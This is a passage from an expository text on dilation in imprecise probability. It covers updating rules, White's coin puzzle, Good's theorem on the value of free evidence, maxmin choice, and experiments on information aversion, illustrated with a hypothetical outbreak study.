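A thick coin shows how the last two can differ. It lands black with probability 0.3, white with probability 0.3 and on its edge with probability 0.4. Someone tosses it twice and reports a colour each time. If it lands on its edge, the reporter chooses a colour for reasons nobody else knows. Each report is "black" with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and hearing one report leaves the range for the other unchanged. But the reporter's choices on the two tosses might be connected, so the reports are dependent under some functions in the set.

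Pedersen and Wheeler use these distinctions to separate two kinds of dilation. Dilation is "proper" if the credal set correctly represents what people know about how the events are related, and "improper" if it leaves some of that knowledge out. Suppose an analyst knows that the alarm sounded before two-thirds of all outbreaks, whichever strain caused them, but forgets to include this in the credal set. If the set then lets outbreaks that follow an alarm be more or less likely to grow than others, the alarm will dilate the probability of a catastrophe. That dilation would be improper, and adding the missing knowledge would remove it.

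This is a useful check, but Pedersen and Wheeler also apply it to White's puzzle. They propose a model in which the writing and the toss are dependent, as Joyce holds, but the writing is irrelevant to the player's estimate of heads, as White holds. They do this by fixing the probability of heads at 1/2 once "G" has come up.

The difficulty is that heads starts at exactly 1/2. If the writing leaves both ends of that range unchanged, then every function must still give heads a probability of 1/2 after seeing it, so heads and the writing are independent under every function. Let u be the probability that "G" faces up. G is true in two cases: when "G" faces up and the coin has landed heads, and when "not G" faces up and it has landed tails. So

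P(G) = u × (1/2) + (1 − u) × (1/2) = 1/2

The player who was supposed to know nothing about G now has to give it a probability of exactly 1/2. No credal set updated by conditioning can combine a fair coin, an unknown G and writing that is irrelevant to the toss. Pedersen and Wheeler avoid this by using one set of probabilities to estimate the toss from the writing and another to estimate the writing from the toss. That seems more like a decision not to use conditioning than a fuller description of what the player knows. They say they want to show how flexible imprecise models are, more than to defend this one as correct.

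Pedersen and Wheeler also offer a betting argument for keeping the estimate at 1/2. Suppose a player wins one euro for guessing the toss correctly and loses one for guessing wrongly. A player who sees "G" and picks heads or tails by tossing another fair coin is right half the time whatever g is, so the expected loss is zero. A player who always guesses heads is not protected in this way against an opponent who knows this and can choose g. However, random guessing would also have zero expected loss in Walley's example of two linked tosses, where Pedersen and Wheeler accept that dilation is reasonable. The betting argument therefore shows that random guessing is safe, but not that the writing is irrelevant.

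### Does the problem disappear without numbers?

If dilation came from using sets of probability functions, it should vanish in a theory without them. Eva and Stern tested this with a theory that uses only comparisons, such as "I am at least as confident in X as in Y". The player is equally confident in heads and tails because the coin is fair. With no evidence about G, the player makes no comparison between G and "not G", which is different from being equally confident in them, just as having no opinion about two restaurants is different from thinking them equally good.

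In this theory, someone who has learned F compares X with Y as they compared "X and F" with "Y and F" beforehand. If the player sees "G" and is still equally confident in heads and tails, then before the toss the player must have been equally confident in "heads and G" and "tails and not G".

Eva and Stern add one weak assumption: if someone is at least as confident in "X without Y" as in "Y without X", they are at least as confident in X as in Y. If the player still regarded heads and tails as equally likely once "G" came up, they would be exactly as confident in "heads and G" as in "tails and not G". The first is heads without "not G" and the second is "not G" without heads, so the player would have to be exactly as confident in heads as in "not G". By the same reasoning, they would have to be exactly as confident in tails as in G. But the player was equally confident in heads and tails,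 so they would also have to be equally confident in G and "not G", which contradicts the starting point. The player therefore has to stop regarding heads and tails as equally likely once "G" comes up, and likewise if "not G" comes up.

Dropping the added assumption doesn't help much, because the result would be harder to accept than the original puzzle. Eva and Stern show that the player would then no longer be able to compare the probabilities of heads and tails after learning whether G is true, even without seeing the coin.

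They see three ways out, each of which gives up something:

- The player can refuse to compare heads with tails from the start, despite knowing that the coin is fair.
- The player can be equally confident in G and "not G", despite having no evidence about either.
- The player can keep the current opinion while knowing that it will later give way to having none.

Eva and Stern don't choose between these. White would take the second, so their result doesn't refute White, but it makes that position harder to defend. A general rule that ignorance requires equal confidence also leads to absurd results. Take two statements, p and q, that someone knows nothing about. Applied to the four combinations of true and false, the rule makes "p and q" as likely as "q but not p". Applied to the three possibilities "p", "q but not p" and "neither", it makes p as likely as "q but not p". So p would be no more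 likely than "p and q", even though p can be true when q is false.

In favour of the third way out, Eva and Stern point out that someone can defer to a future opinion only if there is one. An adviser who replies "I don't have a clue" has given no advice to ignore. One objection is that the future self has no opinion precisely because it has more evidence. This objection would be stronger if the evidence had undermined the belief that the coin is fair, but in White's puzzle it doesn't. The coin was fair, and the player now has information about how one toss landed but cannot interpret it.

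Not all dilation carries over to comparisons. Suppose the player knows that the coin favours heads, but not by how much. With credal sets, the player would still lose the judgement that heads is likelier than tails. Eva and Stern report that the player could keep that judgement under a looser theory that uses only comparisons, without breaking any of their basic rules.

### Is a wider range less accurate?

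Another argument against widening a range is that it makes people less accurate. *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, by Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, develops a version of this argument based on guesses. The paper uses "dilating" differently from the rest of the literature, to mean moving from an exact probability to a range without new evidence.

Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.4 and has to guess either that it will rain or that a fair coin will land heads. They should guess heads, which has a probability of 0.5. If they widened their probability for rain to 0.3–0.7, neither guess would be clearly better, so they could guess rain, which is the worse guess by their original probability. Widening the range can allow a bad guess but never rules one out, so a person who cares about guessing correctly should not do it without a reason.

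The more usual approach gives each probability a score for how close it is to the truth. According to Builes and colleagues, such scores don't rule out arbitrary widening. On one version of this approach, someone who gives intelligent life on other planets a probability of 0.1 could widen it to 0–1 and then narrow it to 0.9, just because the new belief was more fun. They take this as a reason to judge accuracy by guesses.

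White's player receives new evidence, so this argument doesn't show that the player's wide range after the toss is irrational. It applies more directly to the reflection principle, under which the player should adopt the wide range before the toss. Builes and colleagues call that kind of change irrational. Their argument therefore gives some support to people who keep 1/2 now and expect to have a wider range later.

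They also conclude that accuracy gives no reason against the opposite move, from a range to any probability function in the credal set. A person whose range had dilated could therefore choose a single number. Builes and colleagues accept that many people will find this permission unintuitive. If the person chooses after the finding, their probability can rise whatever the finding is. In the study of laboratory and animal strains, they could choose 0.15 for a catastrophe (C) if the threat was the laboratory strain (E) and 0.10 if it was the animal strain. Both numbers are within the updated ranges and above the starting probability of 0.075, but no single function in the set gives both. To rule out such predictable rises, the person would have to choose one function before the study and stick to it, which amounts to having a single probability all along.

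### What other updating rules cost

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider two types of remedy: changing the updating rule and allowing only credal sets that can't dilate. The two best-known alternatives to conditioning come from the theory of belief functions, a related way of representing weak evidence. Arthur Dempster proposed one in the 1960s, and Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the other, the geometric rule, in 1977.

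Dempster's rule changes the upper probability, and the geometric rule changes the lower one:

Dempster: upper P(X given F) = upper P(X and F) / upper P(F)

Geometric: lower P(X given F) = lower P(X and F) / lower P(F)

In each case, applying the formula to "not X" and subtracting the result from 1 gives the other end of the range. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) explain in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities* that, for a large class of credal sets, Dempster's rule keeps only the functions that gave the finding its highest probability, and the geometric rule keeps only those that gave it its lowest. Both rules then condition the functions they keep, whereas ordinary conditioning keeps every function in the set.

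The puzzle of the three prisoners, in which one of them asks a guard to name another who will die, shows what can go wrong. Let d be the probability that the guard names the second prisoner when free to choose, which happens only if the asker is to be pardoned. The guard must name the second prisoner if the third is to be pardoned, so

P(guard names the second) = 1/3 + d/3

P(asker is pardoned given that the guard names the second) = d / (1 + d)

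Conditioning lets d take any value and gives a range of 0 to 1/2 for the asker's chance. Dempster's rule uses only the value that makes the guard's answer most probable, which is d = 1 if the guard names the second prisoner and d = 0 if the guard names the third. This amounts to assuming that the guard prefers whichever name was given. Whatever the guard answers, the asker's chance rises from 1/3 to exactly 1/2 under Dempster's rule and falls to 0 under the geometric rule.

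Gong and Meng call this kind of change "sure loss", because it exposes people to bets that lose money whatever happens. A gambler who gives the asker a 1/3 chance of a pardon would sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the pardon comes. If the gambler then used Dempster's rule, after either answer they would think the ticket was worth 50 cents and would buy it back for 45, losing 5 cents whether or not the pardon comes.

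Conditioning never leads to sure loss. Gong and Meng argue that how troubling dilation is depends on the range's purpose. If the range estimates one true but unknown probability, a study that is certain to widen it seems counterproductive. If its ends are the prices at which someone would bet, a wider range just means they turn down more bets, which isn't irrational the way accepting a sure loss would be.

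Whether evidence is helpful can also depend on which rule is used. Gong and Meng describe an invented election poll that asked people which of two candidates they supported and which party they identified with. Forty percent answered both questions, 20 percent gave only a party, 20 percent gave only a candidate, and 20 percent answered neither. The answers are evenly split, so the next table applies to either candidate, whichever party a voter identifies with.

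| | Probability that a voter supports the candidate |
|---|---|
| Before learning the voter's party | 0.30–0.70 |
| After, by conditioning | 0.17–0.83 |
| After, by Dempster's rule | 0.29–0.71 |
| After, by the geometric rule | 0.33–0.67 |

Conditioning and Dempster's rule both dilate the estimate, but the geometric rule narrows it whichever party the voter names. Asking the question is then enough to shrink the range, a constriction that conditioning on finitely many findings cannot produce. For the class of credal sets that Gong and Meng study, whenever Dempster's rule or the geometric rule dilates an event on a pair of findings, the other rule constricts it. Conditioning gives ranges at least as wide as those from either rule.

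Dempster's rule has one advantage over conditioning and the geometric rule. It can narrow an event's range when that range starts at 0 to 1, whereas the other two leave it there after any finding with a lower probability above zero. A puzzle by the statistician Andrew Gelman shows the effect. The world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, nobody knows who is better, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Conditioning widens the probability of heads from 1/2 to 0–1 and leaves the boxer's chance at 0–1. Dempster's rule keeps the probability of heads at 1/2 and moves the boxer's chance to exactly 1/2.

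Gong and Meng think the right answer depends on what the witness meant. If the witness saw both events and noticed that the results matched, the wide ranges make sense. If the witness knew that the coin decides the fight, the boxer's chance is 1/2. The report then describes how the world works, and the opposite report would describe a different world instead of another outcome of the same game. Dempster's rule may suit reports of that kind.

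It doesn't prevent dilation in White's puzzle, however. Gelman's puzzle leaves open how the coin and the fight are related, so the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1, and Dempster's rule can select the functions that make a match certain. In White's puzzle, the coin is fair and its toss has nothing to do with whether G is true, so every function gives "G" landing face up a probability of 1/2. Because all the functions tie for both the highest and the lowest probability of that result, both alternative rules give the same range as conditioning.

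Augustin and Schollmeyer discuss a compromise that keeps only the functions under which the finding was at least a set fraction, such as half, as probable as under the most favourable function. A fraction of 0 gives ordinary conditioning, and a fraction of 1 gives Dempster's rule. The compromise avoids relying only on the most extreme functions, but any fraction above 0 still breaks the consistency requirements that Walley used to justify conditioning. In White's puzzle, it gives the same result as ordinary conditioning.

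### Trying the remedies on the outbreak study

The study of the two strains has the same feature, because every function gives the laboratory strain a probability of 0.5. Dempster's rule, the geometric rule and the compromise therefore all leave the dilation unchanged. If the probability of the laboratory strain could lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, Dempster's rule would give C a range of about 0.067–0.133 after E, instead of 0.025–0.175. But C would still dilate, because its probability was 0.07–0.08 before the study and would be 0–0.10 after "not E".

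Another remedy is to follow the philosopher Henry Kyburg, who based probabilities on reference classes (groups of similar cases with a known frequency) and preferred the class that gave the most precise figure. Pedersen and Wheeler note that his theory avoids dilation but conflicts with conditioning, and that in some contrived cases new information can still make its estimates less precise.

An outbreak of the laboratory strain belongs to two reference classes: all outbreaks, half of which grow into a catastrophe, and laboratory outbreaks, for which the proportion is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The preference for precision removes the dilation by selecting 0.5, which gives C a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 after E and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 after "not E".

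But the same preference gives a different answer when applied to the whole catastrophe. Across all years, C has a probability of exactly 0.075, while in laboratory years its probability has a range of 0.05–0.15. Choosing the more precise figure now means using 0.075 and ignoring the finding. Someone who applied the preference to each figure separately would therefore give an outbreak a probability of 0.2, growth a probability of 0.5 and the whole catastrophe a probability of 0.075, although 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.10.

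Ignoring the finding for every purpose would at least be consistent, but would discard what everyone agrees the study shows about outbreaks. Ignoring it for C alone keeps that information, but 0.075 is the right answer only if outbreaks of the laboratory strain are exactly half as likely to grow as outbreaks of the animal strain. The next table lists the assumption behind each remedy.

| Remedy | C, after E | C, after not E | Assumption about growth |
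|---|---|---|---|
| None (conditioning) | 0.05–0.15 | 0–0.10 | Only that half of all outbreaks grow |
| Dempster's or the geometric rule | 0.05–0.15 | 0–0.10 | The same |
| Ignore the finding for C | 0.075 | 0.075 | Laboratory outbreaks are half as likely to grow |
| Use the pooled figure for growth | 0.10 | 0.05 | Both strains are equally likely to grow |
| Restrict the credal set | 0.087–0.113 | 0.037–0.063 | The strains' probabilities of growth differ by at most 0.2 |

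We can also get a single number by weighting the functions in the set. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, propose credal sets about credal sets, partly to deal with dilation. They conjecture that, as more levels are added, the weights at the top approach an even spread over the original functions, and their simulations support this. If we spread the weight evenly over the possible values in the outbreak study, the average probability that a laboratory outbreak grows is 0.5. This again gives 0.10 for C after E and 0.05 after "not E", but the even weighting has no more evidence behind it than the maximum entropy rule.

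Restricting the credal set works as a way to avoid dilation if the restriction is true. It can't prevent dilation in general, because Theorem 2.4 shows that a theory with both fair coins and ranges of probability must allow some events to dilate. Density ratio sets avoid this only by giving up fair coins. White's puzzle assumes that the player has no knowledge that would restrict g. If the player knew that g was between 0.6 and 0.8, heads would have a probability of 0.6–0.8 after "G" came up and 0.2–0.4 otherwise, so it wouldn't dilate.

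For the outbreak study, experts may well have evidence for a limit such as the 0.2 in the last row of the table. Leaving that evidence out would make the dilation improper in Pedersen and Wheeler's sense. Without such evidence, the narrower range is no better founded than the single numbers above it in the table.

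## Could it be rational to refuse free information?

People who use single probabilities and maximise expected utility have no reason to refuse free information before a decision. For people who use ranges, whether refusing is rational depends on how they choose when the functions in the credal set rank the options differently, and on whether they can stick to a plan. Under one widely used rule, they should pay to avoid the study of the two strains.

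### Good's theorem

The theorem that Good published in 1967 compares choosing now with choosing after learning which of several findings is true. Let U(a given E) be the expected utility of option a once someone has learned E, calculated with a single probability function p. If the possible findings are E1 to En, choosing now is worth

the largest value, over all options a, of p(E1) × U(a given E1) + … + p(En) × U(a given En)

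because a person who chooses now has to take the same option whichever finding is true. A person who waits can choose the best option for each finding, which is worth

p(E1) × (largest U(a given E1)) + … + p(En) × (largest U(a given En))

The second value is never smaller than the first. Let a* be the best option for someone who chooses now. After any finding, a* is still available, so the best option is at least as good as a*, and each term in the second sum is at least as large as the matching term for a* in the first. Waiting is strictly better if some finding with a positive probability would make another option better than a*.

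*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns, one full of black marbles and the other full of white ones. A fair coin decides which urn a marble comes from, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Someone who doesn't know which urn was chosen should take the bet, because its expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Someone who can find out first will bet only if it was the black urn, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. The theorem is about expectations, so a person may still be disappointed by what they learn. If they learn that it was the white urn, the expected value of their best option falls from 1 to 0.

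Evidence is free in Good's sense only if learning it doesn't change the options or the value of any outcome. Being told who the murderer is before reading *Murder on the Orient Express* isn't free in this sense, even if it costs no money, because it spoils the book. Good also assumed that exactly one of the possible findings is true and that the person can tell which.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, describes a clock with one hand, which points to one of four positions. From a distance, an observer can tell only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two next to it. If it points to 1, the observer knows that it points to 4, 1 or 2, and so gives an even number a probability of 2/3. Wherever the hand points, a glance makes the wrong answer look more likely. Suppose bets on "even" and "odd" each win 40 cents if right and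 lose 60 cents if wrong. An observer who doesn't look will turn down both bets, but one who looks and conditions on what they see will take the wrong one and lose 60 cents. Here even a person with single probabilities should refuse to look. The study of the two strains doesn't have this problem, because its two possible findings form a partition and everyone will know which one it produced.

### A free study that makes things worse

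Suppose the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1, and full protection against it costs 0.09 in the same units. Before the study, the catastrophe has a probability of exactly 0.075, so the expected loss without protection is 0.075. Protection costs more than that, so it isn't worth buying under any function in the credal set.

After the study, the probability of the catastrophe is 0.05–0.15 if the threat is the laboratory strain and 0–0.10 if it is the animal strain. In either case, protection is now worth 0.09 under some functions in the credal set but not under others, so the person needs a rule for choosing. The maxmin rule, which economists often use to model people who dislike ambiguity, is to choose the option with the highest minimum expected value over the credal set. Without protection, the worst expected loss is 0.15 for the laboratory strain and 0.10 for the animal strain. Both are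 above 0.09, so a person who follows this rule buys protection whatever the study finds.

This person can work out in advance that without the study they will decline protection and expect to lose 0.075, while with the study they are certain to spend 0.09. The free study therefore raises their expected loss by 0.09 − 0.075 = 0.015, and they would pay up to that amount to stop it.

Good's proof fails here because no single function gives both of these worst cases. The next table shows the expected loss under four functions in the set. As before, b1 is the probability that a laboratory outbreak grows.

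| b1 | C, after E | C, after not E | Loss without the study | Loss with the study, if this function made the choice | Loss with the study, under the maxmin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.09 |
| 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.045 | 0.09 |

Good's theorem holds in every row, because the study would not worsen the expected outcome under any function if that function alone determined the later choice. Bradley and Steele compare the credal set to a committee whose members would each welcome the evidence if they were in charge. But no member is in charge, and each knows that the committee will buy protection whatever the study finds, so they all vote against the study.

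The study makes things worse only if protection costs between 0.075 and 0.15. Below that range the person would buy protection with or without the study, and above it they would never buy it, so the study can't change the decision.

The loss can be as large as everything at stake. In another of Bradley and Steele's examples, two urns hold ten marbles each, ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, and nobody knows how they are divided. A fair coin again picks the urn, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. The bet is worth exactly 1 to someone who doesn't know which urn the coin picked. Once they know, its expected value could be anything from −1 to 3, so the maxmin rule tells them to turn it down. They would pay almost 1 to avoid hearing which urn it is. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld had analysed a similar decision in 2008, in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*

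### Making a plan and keeping to it

The person who pays to avoid the study takes their own later choice as given and plans around it. Decision theorists call this sophisticated choice, and the usual example is Odysseus, who knew that the sirens' song would make him jump overboard and had his crew tie him to the mast. But the person could instead decide now what to do after each finding and then keep to that plan, which is called resolute choice.

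The study makes four plans possible. We can judge each by its worst expected loss before the study, when the person doesn't yet know which strain is the threat.

| Plan | Expected loss, judged beforehand | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Never buy protection | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Always buy it | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Buy it only if the threat is the laboratory strain | 0.045–0.095 | 0.095 |
| Buy it only if the threat is the animal strain | 0.07–0.12 | 0.12 |

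Under the maxmin rule, the best plan is never to buy protection, which is also what the person would do without the study. A resolute chooser therefore has no reason to pay either to avoid the study or to have it. But the alarm that made the probability of a catastrophe exactly 0.10 or exactly 0.05 would be worth something to them. If they bought protection only when the alarm sounded, their expected loss would be 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.07, which is 0.005 less than if they never bought it.

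Ye generalises this result. People who are certain that they will follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand never do worse, by their own earlier standard, with more informative evidence. This is because more informative evidence makes more plans available without removing any. Suppose one weather forecast is right 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent, whether or not it is going to rain. Someone who follows the second forecast will carry an umbrella on 80 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry ones. They could get the same result from the better forecast by carrying an umbrella seven times in eight when it predicts rain and one time in eight when it doesn't. But no way of using the worse forecast would let them carry an umbrella on 90 percent of rainy days and only 10 percent of dry ones, as they could by following the better one.

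This argument doesn't require expected utility or even a complete ranking of the options. For rules that just sort options into permissible and impermissible, Ye needs only that adding options never makes an impermissible option permissible. Most rules for imprecise probabilities satisfy this condition.

Keeping to the plan is the hard part. If the threat turns out to be the laboratory strain, the resolute person has to turn down protection at 0.09 when the worst expected loss without it is 0.15. That is now the wrong choice by the rule they use for all their other decisions, and most writers on the value of evidence think it irrational to act against one's current preferences for the sake of an old plan. Defenders of resolute choice reply that a person is a single agent who lasts through time, so it is inconsistent to think a plan best and then abandon it when the expected occasion arrives.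 Ye doesn't take a side. The result applies only to people who are certain to be resolute, and someone without that certainty may still have reason to avoid the study.

In the outbreak example, being resolute means ignoring the study. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that ignoring information can be the better policy for people who use sets of probabilities, even when the information is relevant to what they want to predict. Bradley and Steele remark that any sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence rather than pay to avoid it. But the person in their examples cannot count on ignoring the evidence, because anyone who follows the maxmin rule must act on it once they have it.

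### Rules that allow either choice

The maxmin rule chooses by the worst case in the credal set, even when the functions in the set favour different options. Other rules sometimes leave the choice open. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one function in the set. Maximality, a slightly looser rule, forbids an option only if some other option is better under every function. Before the study, both rules require the person to decline protection. After either finding, some functions favour buying it and others don't, so both rules permit either choice.

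A person who uses one of these rules can't predict what they will do after the study. Bradley and Steele suggest that each function should then give the study a set of expected values, one for every combination of later choices that the rule permits. For example, the function in the last row of the earlier table gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.15 after E and 0 otherwise.

| After E | After not E | Expected loss |
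|---|---|---|
| Buy | Decline | 0.045 |
| Decline | Decline | 0.075 |
| Buy | Buy | 0.09 |
| Decline | Buy | 0.12 |

Without the study, the expected loss is 0.075, between the best and worst expected losses with the study. In Bradley and Steele's version of maximality, one option beats another only if its worst value is better than the other's best under every function. Neither having the study nor avoiding it beats the other, so the person may do either.

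They prove that a person who follows this rule is always permitted to accept free evidence. For any function in the set, the option that ranks highest under it after each finding is permitted, because no other option can beat that one under every function. One possible result of learning is therefore that the person chooses the highest-ranked option under that function after every finding. By Good's theorem, this is at least as good under that function as not learning, so not learning can't beat learning. Bradley and Steele add that the same is true of Levi's rule.

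This guarantee is limited, because in the outbreak example the rule also permits the person to pay any amount below 0.045 to avoid the study. That is three times the most they would pay under the maxmin rule. The payment can be this high because of the last row of the table, where the person declines protection when they need it according to this function, and buys it when they don't. Since the rule permits both of those choices, it also permits the person to pay to avoid making them.

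A condition called independence requires people to rank two plans the same way before and after learning E if the plans differ only in what happens after E. The maxmin rule violates this condition. Before learning E, it ranks "never buy" above "buy only after E", because their worst-case losses are 0.075 and 0.095 respectively, but after E it ranks buying above declining. Any reversal like this gives a sophisticated chooser a reason to pay to avoid information in some decision. Levi's rule and maximality avoid such reversals by leaving some options unranked, and Bradley and Steele think that people who use ranges can't do better than this. They conclude that we should give up the idea that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational, and insist only that a decision rule never require it, a standard that Levi's rule and maximality meet but the maxmin rule doesn't.

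### Trusting one's better-informed self

Molinari (2023) argues in *Trust the Evidence* that people who use ranges of probabilities may pay to avoid a study and still respect evidence in one sense, because they defer to the opinions they would have after learning it. The reflection principle that White used against dilation was one attempt to define this deference, but it requires people to adopt any range they expect to have later. Molinari instead proposes a principle about bets, called Strong Total Trust.

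A person finds a bet favourable if it has a positive expected value under every probability function in their credal set. They trust their informed self if, on learning only that the informed self would find some bet favourable, they would find it favourable too. Molinari proves that people who update by conditioning on a partition always trust their informed selves in this way, provided that every function in the set gives each possible outcome a probability above zero. After any finding that makes the bet favourable to the informed self, every function gives it a positive expected value. If the person learns only that one of those findings occurred, each function's expected value for the bet is an average of these positive values, so it is also positive.

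Suppose protection cost only 0.04. After E, it would be worth buying on every function, since the probability of the catastrophe would be at least 0.05. After "not E", it would be worth buying on some functions but not on others. Suppose also that a person could arrange in advance to buy protection exactly when their informed self was sure it was worth buying. On every function, that arrangement would be better than never buying, so the person would be glad to let their informed self decide.

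At a price of 0.09, the functions disagree after both findings, so the informed self is never sure and has no verdict to defer to. A person can therefore trust their informed self completely in Molinari's sense and still pay to avoid the study, because they want to avoid how the maxmin rule chooses when there is no verdict. Molinari's result answers the charge that people with imprecise probabilities disregard evidence, but the study still leaves this person 0.015 worse off.

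A stronger principle, which requires people to adopt an expert's whole credal set once they know what it is, also survives dilation. Joyce's reply to White relied on a similar idea. Molinari prefers the weaker principle because the stronger one rules out deferring to experts who are unsure of their own expertise. In one example, each of three scientists gives a probability of 0.8 to a different one of three possibilities, and 0.1 to each of the other two. The most accurate scientist is the one who favours the true possibility, so anyone who learns that this scientist gives 0.8 to the first possibility can infer that it is true and should give it a probability of 1. Copying the 0.8 would be a mistake, although it seems reasonable to regard the most accurate scientist as an expert.

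### Building the later ambiguity into the first estimate

Economists who use the maxmin rule often avoid the problem by restricting the credal set. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider set out the standard restriction in 2003, which requires the set to be rectangular. If one function in the set has some probability after E, and another has some probability after "not E", the set must also contain a function that has both.

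The credal set for the two strains isn't rectangular. It contains a function that gives C a probability of 0.15 after E and another that gives it 0.10 after "not E", but no function that gives both. To make the set rectangular, we have to add every missing combination. Since each strain is the threat in half of all years, the starting probability of a catastrophe then runs from

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.025 to 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.125

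The ranges after the study stay the same, but the starting estimate is no longer exactly 0.075.

| Credal set | C, before | C, after E | C, after not E | Buys protection before the study? | Buys it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.075 | 0.05–0.15 | 0–0.10 | No | Yes, either way |
| Rectangular | 0.025–0.125 | 0.05–0.15 | 0–0.10 | Yes | Yes, either way |

With the rectangular set, the worst expected loss before the study is 0.125, so the person buys protection at once. The study no longer changes the decision, so they have no reason to avoid it. Dilation also disappears, as it does with any rectangular set, because the upper probability before the study is a weighted average of the upper probabilities after it, which can't all be above their average.

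But the new set contradicts the known fact that half of all outbreaks grow into a catastrophe. The function that gives C a probability of 0.125 implies that five-sixths of them grow, and the one that gives 0.025 implies that only one-sixth do. The person has discarded the pooled figure to make their choices consistent. In Walley's example, they would have to say before any toss that the second toss of a fair coin has a probability anywhere from 0 to 1 of landing heads.

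A set is also rectangular only for a particular study. If the study classified outbreaks by country instead of by strain, the person would need a different credal set and might start with a different range for the same catastrophe. A person who tried to be consistent about every possible study at once would end up with single probabilities. Bradley and Steele read a 1993 theorem by Epstein and Le Breton as showing that people who rank all their options can't both keep imprecise probabilities and be sure never to avoid information.

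Rectangular sets make sense when the ambiguity after each finding is separate. If nobody had a pooled figure, and one team had estimated growth for laboratory outbreaks and another for animal outbreaks, both growth figures could be at the top of their ranges at once. The set would then be rectangular without anyone adding functions to it.

### Do people avoid such information?

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested whether people behave as the maxmin rule predicts. In their experiment, 91 Princeton undergraduates valued $20 bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. Before one of these bets, the computer displayed a message saying which colour the ball was. The colour of a chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mixture of two colours determined whether the message was true.

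This has the same structure as White's painted coin. If participants think the message has between a 20 and an 80 percent chance of being true, their probability for either colour widens from exactly 0.5 to a range of 0.2–0.8, whichever colour the message names. The bet's value would fall from $10 to $4 for someone who follows the maxmin rule and cares only about expected winnings. People who like ambiguity should value the bet more after the message.

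Shishkin and Ortoleva also measured what the message was worth to participants by asking whether they would accept a smaller prize to receive it or would need a larger one. They identified each person's attitude to ambiguity by comparing bets on urns with known and unknown contents. After excluding two people who gave plainly unreasonable answers, they classified 35 as averse to ambiguity, 37 as neutral and 17 as ambiguity-seeking.

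| | Averse | Neutral | Seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued the bet less after the message | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Valued it the same | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Valued it more | 11% | 30% | 59% |
| Would give up money to avoid the message | 37% | 43% | 18% |
| Gave the message no value either way | 51% | 51% | 65% |
| Would give up money to receive it | 11% | 5% | 18% |

Contrary to the prediction, most ambiguity-averse people did not change their valuation at all. With two outliers excluded, more averse people did not react more strongly either. More than a third of ambiguity-averse people would give up money to avoid the message. Ambiguity-neutral people, who have no reason to do this under the theory, did so slightly more often, so the avoidance probably has some other cause.

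The ambiguity-seeking group behaved more as predicted, with a median increase of $1 in the value of the bet. But this group was small, and Shishkin and Ortoleva used the same answer to classify people and to measure their reactions, so random errors in that answer could have produced part of the effect.

They offer two main explanations for the lack of reaction. People may form a plan before the message arrives and keep to it, as resolute choosers do. This fits the results for both groups, because an ambiguity-averse person's best plan is to ignore the message and an ambiguity-seeking person's best plan is to act on it. Alternatively, people may decide not to process information that would only make them worse off. Some economic models of persuasion and negotiation assume that deliberately ambiguous messages will dilate the listener's probabilities, and their predictions may fail if listeners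 can ignore such messages.

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, obtained a different result with information that was always true. They described two urns with the same contents, 21 balls each. Five balls were green and marked 1, five were blue and marked 2, and the other eleven were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in an unknown proportion. Participants could bet on "1 or 2" or on "3 or 4", and received €10 if they were right and €4 if they were wrong. For the second urn, they learned the colour of the drawn ball before betting, and every payment was 50 cents higher. They then chose which of their two bets to keep.

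Before you learn the colour, the probability of "3 or 4" is exactly 11/21, or about 0.52. If the ball is green, it must be marked 1 or 3. The urn contains five green balls marked 1 and anywhere from none to eleven marked 3, so the probability of a 3 is between 0 and 11/16, or about 0.69. If the ball is blue, the probability of a 4 has the same range. Learning the colour therefore dilates the probability of "3 or 4", whichever colour it is.

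Someone who follows the maxmin rule would keep the bet on the first urn, where the best bet is "3 or 4", with expected winnings of about €7.14. The best bet on the second urn is "1 or 2", whose lowest expected winnings are about €6.38 even with the extra 50 cents. Someone who uses single probabilities and thinks the eleven unknown balls are as likely to be green as blue would learn nothing useful from the colour and would take the extra 50 cents.

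Kops and Pasichnichenko found that 62 percent of participants gave up the higher payments and kept the bet without the information. This choice was significantly correlated with ambiguity aversion, and they argue that neither confusion nor indifference explains it. However, participants had already seen the colour of the ball from the second urn by then, so they were choosing a bet they knew less about rather than refusing to be told something. To treat the choice as a refusal of information, Kops and Pasichnichenko had to assume that participants held the same beliefs about both urns and thought the two colours equally informative. They used a questionnaire to check what participants believed about the urns' contents.

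The two experiments may have had different results because a message that could be a lie is easier to dismiss than a true statement about the colour of the ball, even when people can't tell whether that statement is good or bad news. A finding about which strain is next year's threat would be more like the statement about the ball, since everyone would accept it without knowing what it meant for the chance that an outbreak grows.

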